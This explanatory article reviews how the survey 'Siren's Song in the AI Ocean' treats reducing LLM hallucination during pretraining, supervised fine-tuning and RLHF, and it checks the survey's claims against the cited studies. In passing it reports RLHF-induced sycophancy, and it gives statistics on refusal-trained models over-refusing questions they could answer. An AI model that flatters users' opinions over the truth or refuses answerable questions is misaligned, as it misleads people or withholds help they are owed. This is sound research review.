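# Reducing hallucination during training: the review in Yue Zhang's survey of large language models

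## What does the survey cover, and where does it say hallucination begins?

A large language model is a computer program that uses patterns learned from an enormous body of writing to produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Such models sometimes produce statements that read well but are false, such as an invented medical diagnosis or the wrong parentage for a king. Researchers call this hallucination. In earlier work on translation and summarisation, the word meant output that was nonsensical or unfaithful to the source text. *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) widens the term to suit general-purpose models and reviews what researchers have tried in order to reduce hallucination, from the collection of training data through to the moment of answering. Three sections of the review cover training, one for each stage developers usually follow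 to build a model.

The journal version has fifteen authors. The lead author, Yue Zhang, was a graduate student at Soochow University in China. Zhang and three of the others (Yafu Li, Tingchen Fu and Yu Zhang) completed the survey during internships at Tencent AI Lab, where several of their co-authors worked. The survey first appeared on the preprint server arXiv in September 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. The journal *Computational Linguistics* received it in September 2024, accepted it in June 2025 and published it that December, so parts of the text were more than two years old by then. A different Yue Zhang, at Westlake University, co-wrote a separate survey of factuality in language models. The bibliography site dblp lists one of the Soochow researcher's papers on the Westlake researcher's page, *Yue Zhang 0004*.

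### One question through three stages of training

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is the question of who was the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal. The answer is Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona.

Pretraining comes first and supplies most of the facts a model learns. Developers train the model on a vast amount of text, about two trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 2. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. If enough sentences in the text mention the Portuguese royal family, "Dulce" becomes a likely continuation of "The mother of Afonso II was". The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. The resulting model is also poor at conversation. When asked who Afonso II's mother was,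 it may continue with more quiz questions, because text on the web often lists questions one after another.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pretrained model to answer questions. Developers collect prompts, pair each with the response they want, and continue training on the pairs. The public datasets that Zhang and colleagues list hold between 1,000 and 210,000 examples, far less text than pretraining uses. Even if none of the examples mentions Afonso II, the model learns from other questions to give crisp, confident answers, and it will answer questions about him the same way whether or not it learned the right name in pretraining.

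Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on its own responses. Developers first train a reward model, which predicts which responses people prefer. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. If asked about Afonso II several times, the model might produce "Dulce", "Urraca" and "I don't know". An SFT example would contain only the response its author wrote, but RLHF scores all three, so developers can set how much worse a wrong name should score than an admission of ignorance.

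### What counts as a hallucination

Zhang and colleagues classify hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. An input-conflicting hallucination departs from what the user supplied. In their example, a user asks for a summary of a passage about playing basketball with a friend called Hill, and the summary begins "Lucas and I love playing basketball". They also gave Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan Jobs's mentor had returned to. The model named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs did not mention. By their definition, this is an input conflict even if Eihei-ji is the right temple.

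A context-conflicting hallucination contradicts something the model wrote earlier. For example, a model asked about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, describes Adam Silver for three sentences and then refers to "Stern's words and actions". David Stern was Silver's predecessor.

A fact-conflicting hallucination contradicts established knowledge of the world. In the Afonso II example, the model answered that his mother was Queen Urraca of Castile, who was his wife. Similar near misses come up below. Zhang and colleagues give most of their attention to factual conflicts. They argue that earlier research had already studied the other two types at length and that factual errors do more damage in practice. Factual errors are also harder to check, because a summary can be compared with its source text, while a free-standing claim has no single authoritative reference.

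The preprint of the survey, *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), limited the factual category of hallucination to content unfaithful to established knowledge. The journal version adds anything that such knowledge cannot verify. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many people would exempt unverifiable statements that accord with common sense, such as an idea for a research paper. They still count them as hallucinations, to keep "a clear and actionable standard", but use the same example to concede that hallucinations are not always harmful. The standard can be difficult to apply because whether a claim can be verified depends on the reference used to check it, and they say that choosing the right reference for a given response can be quite hard.

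The survey also distinguishes hallucination from several related faults. One that matters a great deal for training is under-informativeness, a model's tendency to evade questions it should be able to answer. A model that replies "Sorry, I don't know" when asked about the most popular task in language processing in 2022 is under-informative, but it has not hallucinated. Developers could therefore eliminate hallucination, as the survey defines it, with a model that declined every question.

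### Four places where it begins

The survey traces hallucination to four sources. In a short summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, co-author Leyang Cui (2024) links three of them fairly directly to a stage.

The survey traces missing or false knowledge to pretraining. The training text may contain too little about a subject. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark called Head-to-Tail, which sorts factual questions by the popularity of the people and things they concern, and models did poorly on it outside the most popular group. The text may also be outdated, biased or invented, and the model reproduces it. Even when the text is sound, the model may draw the wrong association from it, treating words that often occur close together as though a fact connected them. The error about Urraca of Castile fits this pattern, since her name must appear beside her husband's in many accounts of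 the reign, though nobody has traced that error to its origin. Even when the model has stored a fact, a weakness in recalling it or reasoning with it is enough to produce a false answer. Zheng, Huang and Chang (2023), whom the survey also cites, distinguish memorising, recalling and reasoning with a fact as separate abilities.

Overestimated ability is harder to trace to a training stage. Models often give confident answers to questions beyond their knowledge boundary, the line between what a given model can answer from what it has learned and what it cannot. The evidence in the survey is mixed. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that models could judge with some success whether their own answers were correct. The survey also reports that very large models could assign similar probability distributions to wrong and right answers, and so be equally confident in both. Yin and colleagues (2023)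 found that GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, was much worse than people at recognising unanswerable questions. These results describe models from 2022 and 2023 and are a poor guide to current ones. Cui's summary does not assign overestimation to a stage, which seems right because overestimation appears when a finished model answers, and any of the training stages may have contributed to it.

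Flawed alignment arises during SFT and RLHF, the training after pretraining that fits a model's responses to what people want. Zhang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a model on examples that call for facts it never acquired encourages it to make facts up. RLHF risks sycophancy, in which a model favours the user's opinion over the truth because people tend to prefer agreement. Flawed alignment probably overlaps with another source, overestimated ability. If every SFT example is a confident answer, the model has little chance to learn any other way of responding, and SFT would then be partly responsible for its overconfidence.

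The last source is the way a model generates text, which involves no training. A model fixes each token before it produces the next. Once it has wrongly written "Urraca of Castile", the text that follows builds on that name, and a sentence about her father will be consistent with the mistake. Muru Zhang and colleagues (2023) called this hallucination snowballing, and found that models would stick with an early error even where they could recognise it as one. Most systems also choose at random among the more probable tokens instead of always taking the most probable one, which makes the text more varied but sometimes selects a wrong name over a right one. Yue Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which always taking the most probable token did better on several benchmarks.

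### Measuring truthfulness, and measuring honesty

Much of the evidence on training methods consists of scores on a few benchmarks. One of these, TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), has 817 questions written to draw out so-called imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model is likely to repeat because they are common in human writing. One question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and the correct answer is that they pass through you. In one format, the model writes an answer, and either a person or a version of GPT-3 trained on human verdicts judges it. The GPT-3 judge agreed with people 90 to 96% of the time. In the other format, the model picks from a list. For the watermelon question, the list includes the right answer and three false ones (a melon grows in your stomach, you get sick, you have bad dreams), but not "I don't know".

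SimpleQA, by Wei and colleagues (2024), has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single unambiguous answer. A version of ChatGPT grades every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "not attempted" grade makes the benchmark useful here because accuracy alone can hide a large difference in false answers. If model A answers all of 100 questions, it might get 40 right and 60 wrong. Model B might get 40 right and 5 wrong, and respond "I don't know" to the other 55. Both have an accuracy of 40%, but model A gives twelve times as many false answers. Accuracy gives no credit for either a false answer or an "I don't know", so a developer who trains for accuracy has a reason to make the model guess. An honest model answers when it has the knowledge and admits when it lacks it, so a score must account for abstentions to measure honesty.

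In TruthfulQA's written format, a non-committal reply counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false. A model that refused to answer any of the 817 questions would get a perfect score for truthfulness, so evaluators also need to check whether its answers are informative.

SimpleQA's summary measure is the F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among the questions attempted, and correct answers among all questions. With C correct answers, A attempts and N questions in total, it works out as

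F = 2C / (N + A)

which gives model A 0.40 and model B about 0.55. So the F-score does reward abstention, but it still leaves some room for guessing. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if its chance of being right is p, an average of 2p to the numerator. It therefore pays whenever p is greater than F/2. For model B that means any guess with a better than 28% chance of being right.

Zhang and colleagues report results for nine models, all from 2024 or earlier. Four of them have SimpleQA scores, including GPT-4o (38.8) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (28.9). Each score is a single figure, so a reader cannot tell how many of the remaining questions the model got wrong and how many it declined to answer. Only GPT-4 Turbo has scores for both SimpleQA and TruthfulQA.

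### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The survey's three sections on training take up about five journal pages. Its section on inference, when a finished model is answering, takes up about eight and covers methods such as looking up facts in outside sources, estimating the model's uncertainty and having several models debate an answer. Zhang and colleagues write that these methods "could be more cost-effective and controllable" than changes to training, and that most research has gone into them for that reason. They give no cost figures for the comparison.

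Of the training sections, the journal revision expanded the one on SFT the most. The 2023 text treated SFT in a single discussion, but the journal version divides it into hallucinations that begin in pretraining, which SFT might correct, and hallucinations that SFT itself introduces. Under the second heading it adds an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) on fine-tuning with facts new to the model, two 2024 projects that put refusals into the fine-tuning data, and some work that uses contrastive training to teach models to separate true statements from false ones. The pretraining section gained only a footnote warning that bots wrote part of the Swedish Wikipedia. The RLHF section, where Zhang and colleagues argue for reinforcement learning over fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers, was only copy-edited and cites no research newer than 2023.

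## Does cleaning the pretraining data reduce hallucination?

Zhang and colleagues begin their review of training methods with the pretraining text. Citing a 2023 study of fine-tuning by Chunting Zhou and colleagues, they argue that a model takes most of its knowledge, including false statements, from this text, so developers should remove as much unreliable or unverifiable text as they can before training starts. They also cite Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that researchers could trace facts a model had learned back to its training data.

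Before large language models, researchers could do this kind of cleaning by hand. Llama 2 was trained on two trillion tokens, which is too much text to clean that way. One hand-edited dataset described below contains about 1.3 million tokens of edited sentences, and the Llama 2 text is roughly 1.6 million times as long. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer automatic methods, which select reliable text or filter out bad text. They note that most current filters use simple rules and suggest that researchers look for better ones.

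The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much hallucination comes from false text. A model can also draw a false association from true sentences, as may have happened with Afonso II's mother and wife. To measure the effect of cleaning, researchers would need to train one model on the original text and another on the cleaned text, then count each model's errors. Few of the studies in this part of the survey did this.

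### Hand-cleaned data for small tasks

The older evidence comes from table-to-text generation, in which a model receives a table and writes a description of it. A hallucination in this task is a statement that the table doesn't support, or an input conflict in the survey's terms. Researchers suspected the training data because people who write descriptions often add things they know from elsewhere.

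Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, examined a collection of basketball reports paired with tables of game statistics. About 40% of the reports' content had no source in the tables. For instance, one report mentions that Dwight Howard had missed eleven games with a knee injury, but the table gives only that night's statistics, such as points and rebounds. A model trained on such pairs learns to write about injuries and winning streaks without any data on them, so it makes them up.

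Wang removed the unsupported content and retrained three existing models with all other settings unchanged. Software then extracted claims from the models' reports and checked them against the tables. The share of correct claims rose from 74.8% to 79.9% in the weakest model, from 87.5% to 91.5% in the next, and from 91.9% to 93.1% in the strongest. This measures hallucination directly but narrowly. The software could not catch an invented injury, because the tables have no entry for injuries. Wang cleaned the data with automatic rules that matched phrases such as "Channing Frye furnished 12 points" to entries in the table, although Zhang and colleagues describe the cleaning as manual. The study therefore supports the automatic cleaning that they recommend.

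In *ToTTo*, Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) had annotators edit sentences from Wikipedia, deleting whatever the accompanying table didn't support and replacing unclear pronouns with names. In a sentence about the sprinter Gabriele Becker, they cut the opening clause about a German under-23 title and changed "she" to "Gabriele Becker". They cut something from 85% of the sentences. Models trained on the edited sentences still hallucinated. Human raters judged 76.2% of the best model's sentences faithful, compared with 93.6% of the human-edited ones.

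Zhang and colleagues write that this approach improved factuality. But the main experiments by Parikh and colleagues can't show an improvement, because they include no model trained on the unedited sentences. Parikh and colleagues instead concluded that models struggle to stay faithful even when every training sentence is faithful.

The survey also cites *Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planners* (Gardent et al., 2017) as effectively reducing hallucination. Gardent et al. built a dataset of 21,855 data-text pairs. Their abstract compares its size and diversity with those of an earlier dataset, but contains no claim about hallucination.

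### Filtering at the scale of the web

The survey's examples from large language models are more relevant, but they offer even less evidence about hallucination. OpenAI filtered the pretraining text for GPT-3 by its similarity to collections of high-quality writing. Falcon's developers used hand-written rules to extract good text from the web, and found that well-curated text produced a powerful model. Phi-1.5, with only 1.3 billion parameters, was trained on synthetic text in the style of textbooks and showed many traits of much larger models. Meta gave extra weight to factual sources such as Wikipedia in Llama 2's pretraining text.

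Zhang and colleagues report only results on general ability for Falcon and phi-1.5, and they describe the procedure for GPT-3 and Llama 2 without giving results. A more capable model may well make fewer factual errors, but a gain in general ability doesn't show whether the filter helped by removing falsehoods or badly written pages.

Meta's choice does suggest a testable hypothesis, that a model will make fewer factual errors if it is trained on more reliable text. The closest test in this part of the survey is a 2022 experiment by researchers at NVIDIA and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

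### Training on more Wikipedia

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, first built a test called FactualityPrompts. It has 16,000 short prompts, half true and half false, taken from a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. One true prompt states that Leonardo DiCaprio had a supporting role in *What's Eating Gilbert Grape*, and one false prompt states that Michael Jordan was inactive in the 1980s and 90s. The model writes a continuation of each prompt. Software then discards sentences unlikely to contain a checkable fact, such as questions and first-person statements, and scores the rest.

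The main score is the named-entity error:

named-entity error = H / A

Here A is the number of named entities (people, places, organisations and so on) in the model's text, and H is the number of those that don't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. If a continuation about DiCaprio contains four names and three of them appear in the article, the error is 25%. A second score, the entailment ratio, is the share of continuations that a separate model judges to follow from the most similar sentences in the article. This score is strict because a true statement counts against the model if those sentences don't cover it.

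Both scores are rough. One author fact-checked 200 continuations by hand, and the verdicts correlated with the named-entity error at −0.77. The correlation weakened to −0.46 when two paid annotators were added and the majority verdict was used. The named-entity error would probably miss the mistake about Afonso II, since an article on him would likely name his wife.

Lee and colleagues then took a pretrained model with 1.3 billion parameters and continued its training on Wikipedia. They suspected that ordinary training on Wikipedia would be inefficient because many sentences depend on the ones before them. "He previously served as a U.S. senator from Illinois" is useless if the reader doesn't know who "he" is, and developers usually split documents into chunks for training, which can separate the pronoun from the name. To fix this, they added a topic prefix, which puts the article's title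 in front of every sentence, so each sentence in the article on Barack Obama begins with his name.

They also changed which tokens the model learns from. Ordinary training weights every token in a sentence equally, but factual mistakes are more likely to occur in the second half. For example, the largest model generated the false sentence "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister", where the error comes after "is". The sentence-completion loss, in its simplest version, therefore ignores the model's predictions for the first half of each sentence and trains only on the second half.

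The table gives results for the true prompts. The model generated its text by top-p sampling at 0.9, choosing each token at random from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. A higher diversity score means that ten continuations of the same prompt are more varied.

| Model and further training | Named-entity error | Entailment ratio | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
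| 1.3 billion parameters, none | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 |
| 1.3 billion, Wikipedia alone | 52.5% | 2.8% | 0.85 |
| 1.3 billion, Wikipedia with topic prefix | 34.4% | 4.2% | 0.84 |
| 1.3 billion, prefix and sentence-completion loss | 31.6% | 7.6% | 0.81 |
| 530 billion parameters, none | 33.3% | 11.8% | 0.90 |
| 530 billion, prefix and sentence-completion loss | 18.3% | 19.3% | 0.68 |

More training on Wikipedia alone didn't change the error. Training on the same articles with the prefix cut it by about a third. Adding the sentence-completion loss to the prefix helped a little more, but the loss didn't help without the prefix. In a smaller run with 3,000 prompts, the error was 56.2% with the loss alone and 55.9% with ordinary training on Wikipedia.

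Developers therefore can't assume that adding reliable text alone will reduce errors. The articles were equally accurate with and without the prefix, which helped by making clear what each sentence was about. One error that Lee and colleagues found in their largest model fits this explanation. The model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks. Forman writes similar books, and the model had apparently confused two names that occur in similar contexts.

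The result only partly tests what Meta did with Llama 2. The original pretraining text already included Wikipedia, so the extra training gave the model little new material. Changing the mixture from the start might have a different effect. The experiment also used Wikipedia both to train the model and to check its answers. The prefix may have taught the model to write more like a Wikipedia article, which would lower the error on this test without necessarily helping with facts from elsewhere.

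The gain also came with a drop in the larger model's diversity, from 0.90 to 0.68. A random sample of Wikipedia articles scored 0.77 on the same scale. The lowest error that Lee and colleagues report, 14.5%, also depends on a new sampling method that reduces randomness as each sentence goes on, and with that method diversity dropped to 0.33.

Zhang and colleagues write that the topic prefix improved performance on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. This appears to be a mistake. The results in Lee and colleagues' paper and its appendices come from FactualityPrompts, and they write that TruthfulQA measures a different kind of knowledge, which they call conceptual. A gain on one test is weak evidence of a gain on the other, because larger models did worse in the original TruthfulQA experiments but better on FactualityPrompts, where the error fell from 63.7% in a model with 126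 million parameters to 33.3% in one with 530 billion.

### Why clean text still leaves errors

Even a perfect filter would leave some hallucinations. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a model will make such errors after pretraining even if every sentence in its training text is true.

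Kalai and colleagues start their proof from the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this by treating statements to which it assigns a high probability as valid and the rest as invalid. They show that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at sorting. For facts that follow no pattern and are missing from the training text, no method can sort well, so the model must also produce falsehoods.

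For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they derive a lower limit from how often facts occur in the text. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, each a question with a response. The singleton rate, s, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by N. E is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures how far the model departs from the statistics of its training text and is usually small after pretraining.

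Suppose the text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then the singleton rate s is 0.20, the second term is about 0.005 and the third is about 0.015, so the model will get at least 18% of birthdays wrong, less δ. With a million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to about 0.12 and the minimum error rate falls to about 8%, again less δ.

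The errors concern birthdays that the text leaves out, because the model has 365 dates to choose from and no reason to prefer any of them. A model could memorise all the birthdays mentioned once, but their share can be used to estimate how many are missing. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of a sample consists of things that came up once, the chance that the next thing will be entirely new is about 20%.

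A model could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then imitate its training text poorly, and δ would be large. Pretraining rewards imitation and so pushes δ towards zero, which is why Kalai and colleagues regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have only been pretrained. An earlier version of the theorem, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not include questions or "I don't know" answers.

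The theorem applies better to birthdays than to the name of Afonso II's mother, which probably appears many times in the training text. It also assumes that people ask about subjects in the same proportions as the training text covers them, so users who mostly ask about famous people would see fewer errors than the formula predicts.

Filtering can still remove misconceptions that a model would otherwise copy, but it can't add a birthday that the data lacks. It could even make the problem slightly worse. If a birthday appears on two pages and the filter discards one of them, the fact becomes a singleton, meaning it appears only once in the data.

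Repeating some training examples might help instead. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran simulations with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. Hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once. When they gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, hallucination fell by half in some cases, with the largest drops where once-seen facts were common. The extra weight made the models match the statistics of their training text less closely, which raises δ and so lowers the limit in the formula. N-gram models are far simpler than large language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

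## Can fine-tuning data avoid teaching a model to invent answers?

Zhang and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning can correct errors left by pretraining but can also introduce new ones. The evidence that it introduces errors is much stronger than the evidence that it corrects them.

### Hand-picked and machine-picked examples

Supervised fine-tuning datasets are small enough for people to check by hand. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 examples. They wrote 200 of the responses themselves and took another 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Crowd workers then compared the model's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models, and rated its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

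People can prefer a response that is false, though. In one of the paper's sample conversations, LIMA wrote that Neil Armstrong took the first step on the Moon, then a few turns later wrote that Buzz Aldrin did, "followed by Neil Armstrong a few moments later".

Other researchers used software to choose the examples. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) started with Alpaca, a dataset of 52,002 examples whose responses came from an OpenAI model. They used ChatGPT to score each response for accuracy from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the models trained on the smaller set higher. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 38.8% when trained on the smaller set, 36.9% when trained on a random sample of the same size, and 40.9% when trained on the full dataset.

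The survey states that models fine-tuned on curated data do better on benchmarks such as TruthfulQA. Neither LIMA nor AlpaGasus used that benchmark. *Instruction Mining* (2023), which the survey also cites, does report TruthfulQA scores, but they were lower with selected data than with random data. A Llama 2 model scored 48.3 after training on 10,000 selected examples and 51.6 after 10,000 random ones. With 40,000 examples, the scores were 49.8 and 50.0.

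All four scores are well above the model's 38.8 before fine-tuning, so SFT does seem to raise TruthfulQA scores, but selection added nothing here. The gain may come from learning to write like a careful assistant rather than from corrected facts, since that style would make the model less likely to repeat popular myths. The survey's remaining example, Open-Platypus, combines 25,000 questions from 11 datasets. According to *Reformatted Alignment* (2024), the dataset's developers selected the questions to improve performance in science and logic, which is a different aim from truthfulness.

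Zhang and colleagues also inspected Alpaca themselves and found "a considerable amount of hallucinated answers". They don't say how many examples they read or how many were wrong. ChatGPT's low scores for most of Alpaca give this finding some support, but a response can score badly for being irrelevant as well as for being false.

Zhang and co-authors also mention a 2023 proposal by Mohamed and colleagues to correct models by adding expert-checked facts from specialised fields to the SFT data. Later experiments with new facts make this look risky.

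### How imitation can teach invention

Zhang and colleagues take up an argument made in 2023 by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg that SFT can teach a model to hallucinate. SFT is a form of behaviour cloning, which means the model learns by imitating demonstrations written by annotators, without access to what the annotators knew.

Suppose an annotator from northern Minnesota answers the question "Where is Benedict located?" from memory and writes "Hubbard County". Even if the model never learned that fact in pretraining, fine-tuning pushes it to produce the name of a county. After many such examples, it may name a county just as confidently for other villages it has learned nothing about.

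A model may also have learned facts that an annotator doesn't know. An annotator who has never heard of the Science of Mind movement might respond "I don't know" when asked who founded it. Training on that response would teach a model that can name the founder, Ernest Holmes, to withhold the answer.

### What new facts do to old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They turned facts from the database Wikidata into short questions and first measured which ones the model could already answer. They asked each question ten times, each time after a different set of four worked examples. Each time, they collected one answer generated by always taking the most probable token and 16 sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to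 sort the facts into four grades.

| Grade | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
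| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

For Benedict, the model's guesses included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. A drop in its score therefore suggested that fine-tuning had made it worse at using its existing knowledge.

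The damage depended on how long training lasted. With early stopping, developers halt training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks, which here took 5 to 10 passes through the data. By then the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones from the dataset barely changed its accuracy. After 50 passes it had learned the unknown ones too, and they clearly reduced its accuracy. When the dataset contained only unknown facts, the model's accuracy on highly known questions was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes.

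A simple formula described the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the number of known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the dataset, and u is the same fraction for unknown examples. If the model learns unknown examples that make up 10% of the dataset, the formula predicts that accuracy will fall by about 0.8 percentage points. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

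The harm also spread to kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. This fits the behaviour-cloning argument, because a habit of answering without knowledge would affect every subject. But training on maybe-known facts gave higher accuracy (43.6%) than training on highly known ones (40.5%).

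The study used only PaLM 2-S and short answers. Other researchers have since found similar effects elsewhere, and Yang, Chern and colleagues had already seen one in Llama 2 Chat in *Alignment for Honesty* (2023). They fine-tuned the model on 8,000 trivia questions, including about 2,000 whose answers it could hardly have known. Its accuracy on questions it had previously answered correctly then fell from 100% to 87.7%.

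Early stopping may not always be enough. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and taught some of these facts to small Qwen models in advance. They then fine-tuned the models for three passes. When every field of study in the data was new, accuracy on the fields a model already knew fell by more than half. Accuracy fell much more slowly when the data included some known fields. Adding a few known facts near the end of training also reduced the harm substantially.

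### Replacing the answer with "I don't know"

If the harm comes from training a model to answer questions it can't answer, developers can change the responses in the training data. Zhang and colleagues use the term honesty-oriented SFT for adding honest samples, whose responses admit ignorance. They cite Meta's Llama 3, a 2024 method by Fanqi Wan and colleagues, and the Chinese chatbot project MOSS, which released SFT data containing such samples. Zhang's team writes that models trained this way learned to refuse specific questions, but gives no figures.

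Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset with equal numbers of facts known and unknown to the model, and replaced the answer to every unknown question with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of all questions, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. The table converts their results to outcomes per 100 questions, rounded to whole numbers.

| Response to unknown facts in the training data | Length of training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
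|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Early stopping | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36 | 22 | 41 |
| Correct answer | 50 passes | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34 | 21 | 44 |

With early stopping, relabelling the data lost about 7 right answers and prevented about 35 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. SimpleQA's F-score shows a much smaller benefit, rising only from 0.43 to 0.46, because it has no separate penalty for wrong answers. Relabelling also made long training much safer.

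Zhang and colleagues list contrast training as another approach. It uses contrasting pairs, such as a truthful and an untruthful prompt, to change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token. Only one of their two examples is a fine-tuning method. Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) train a small set of added parameters to move the model's activations towards a more truthful pattern. The 2024 method of Shaolei Zhang, Tian Yu and Yang Feng does not change the language model's parameters. Instead, a separate network learns which activations go with true statements and adjusts the model's activations while it answers, so the method belongs with the survey's inference techniques.

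### Whose ignorance does the label record?

The survey raises two objections to honest samples, and cites no experiment for either. One is that the samples reflect what the annotator doesn't know, when they should reflect what the model doesn't. This criticism is fair when people write refusals based on their own knowledge, as in the Science of Mind example. But developers can ask the model the questions first, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and write "I don't know" only for those it fails to answer correctly.

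Two of the survey's own examples work in a similar way. For Llama 3, Meta took passages from the pretraining text, had the model write questions about them and sampled several answers to each. The model then checked the answers against the passage, and Meta trained it to refuse questions that it kept getting wrong. Wan and colleagues had a stronger model write test questions about the SFT data to find out which facts in it the base model lacked.

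The idea was already circulating soon after the survey's 2023 preprint. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once and checked its answer against the correct one. In their main method, every example keeps the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model got it right and "I am unsure" if it didn't. This labels what the model doesn't know, but still trains it on those facts. In another version, they asked each question ten times and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure, so they could write the labels without checking the answers.

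Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question. In their example, a model asked for the dwarf in *The Lord of the Rings* gives the right name, Gimli, three times and a wrong one seven times. One of their methods turns these answers into ten training examples, three with Gimli and seven with an apology for not knowing. The model therefore learns from the proportion of right answers instead of a single judgment of whether it knows the answer.

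Such labels have to fit a particular model. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) used Gekhman and colleagues' method to grade the same 169,164 questions for two models, and classed 71,855 as unknown for Qwen2-7B and 67,324 as unknown for Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning can also make the labels out of date. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on its maybe-known facts alone, 31% of the weakly known facts, which were not in the training data, had moved up at least one grade. Some of that movement is due to chance, because the grades depend on random samples.

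A single answer is a particularly unreliable guide to what a model knows, since the model can guess correctly or fail because of formatting. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, tried to remove the doubtful labels. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the model would answer a question correctly, then kept only the quarter of the training questions on which the classifier's prediction was clearest.

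So the objection about annotators applies to only one way of making honest samples. Another way is to base the labels on the model's own answers, which is workable but imperfect.

### Does the model know when to abstain on new questions?

The survey's other objection is that honest samples generalise poorly to out-of-distribution questions, meaning those unlike the training examples. Later evidence is mixed. Models still abstain on new questions, but they are often worse at judging which ones to abstain on.

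Yang and colleagues' ten-answer method shows both effects. On trivia from the same source as the training data, the fine-tuned model abstained on 67.7% of the questions that neither it nor the original model answered correctly. On a different set, drawn from people's search queries, it abstained on 64.7% of such questions, compared with 19.8% for the original model when told that it could decline. But the fine-tuned model also refused some questions that the original had answered correctly, and this over-conservatism rose from 15.9% on the trivia to 24.4% on the search queries.

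Hanning Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on subject areas that they had left out of training. They scored each model on how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons, with by far the largest gains in the biggest model, which has 13 billion parameters. They concluded that refusal is a skill that carries over between tasks.

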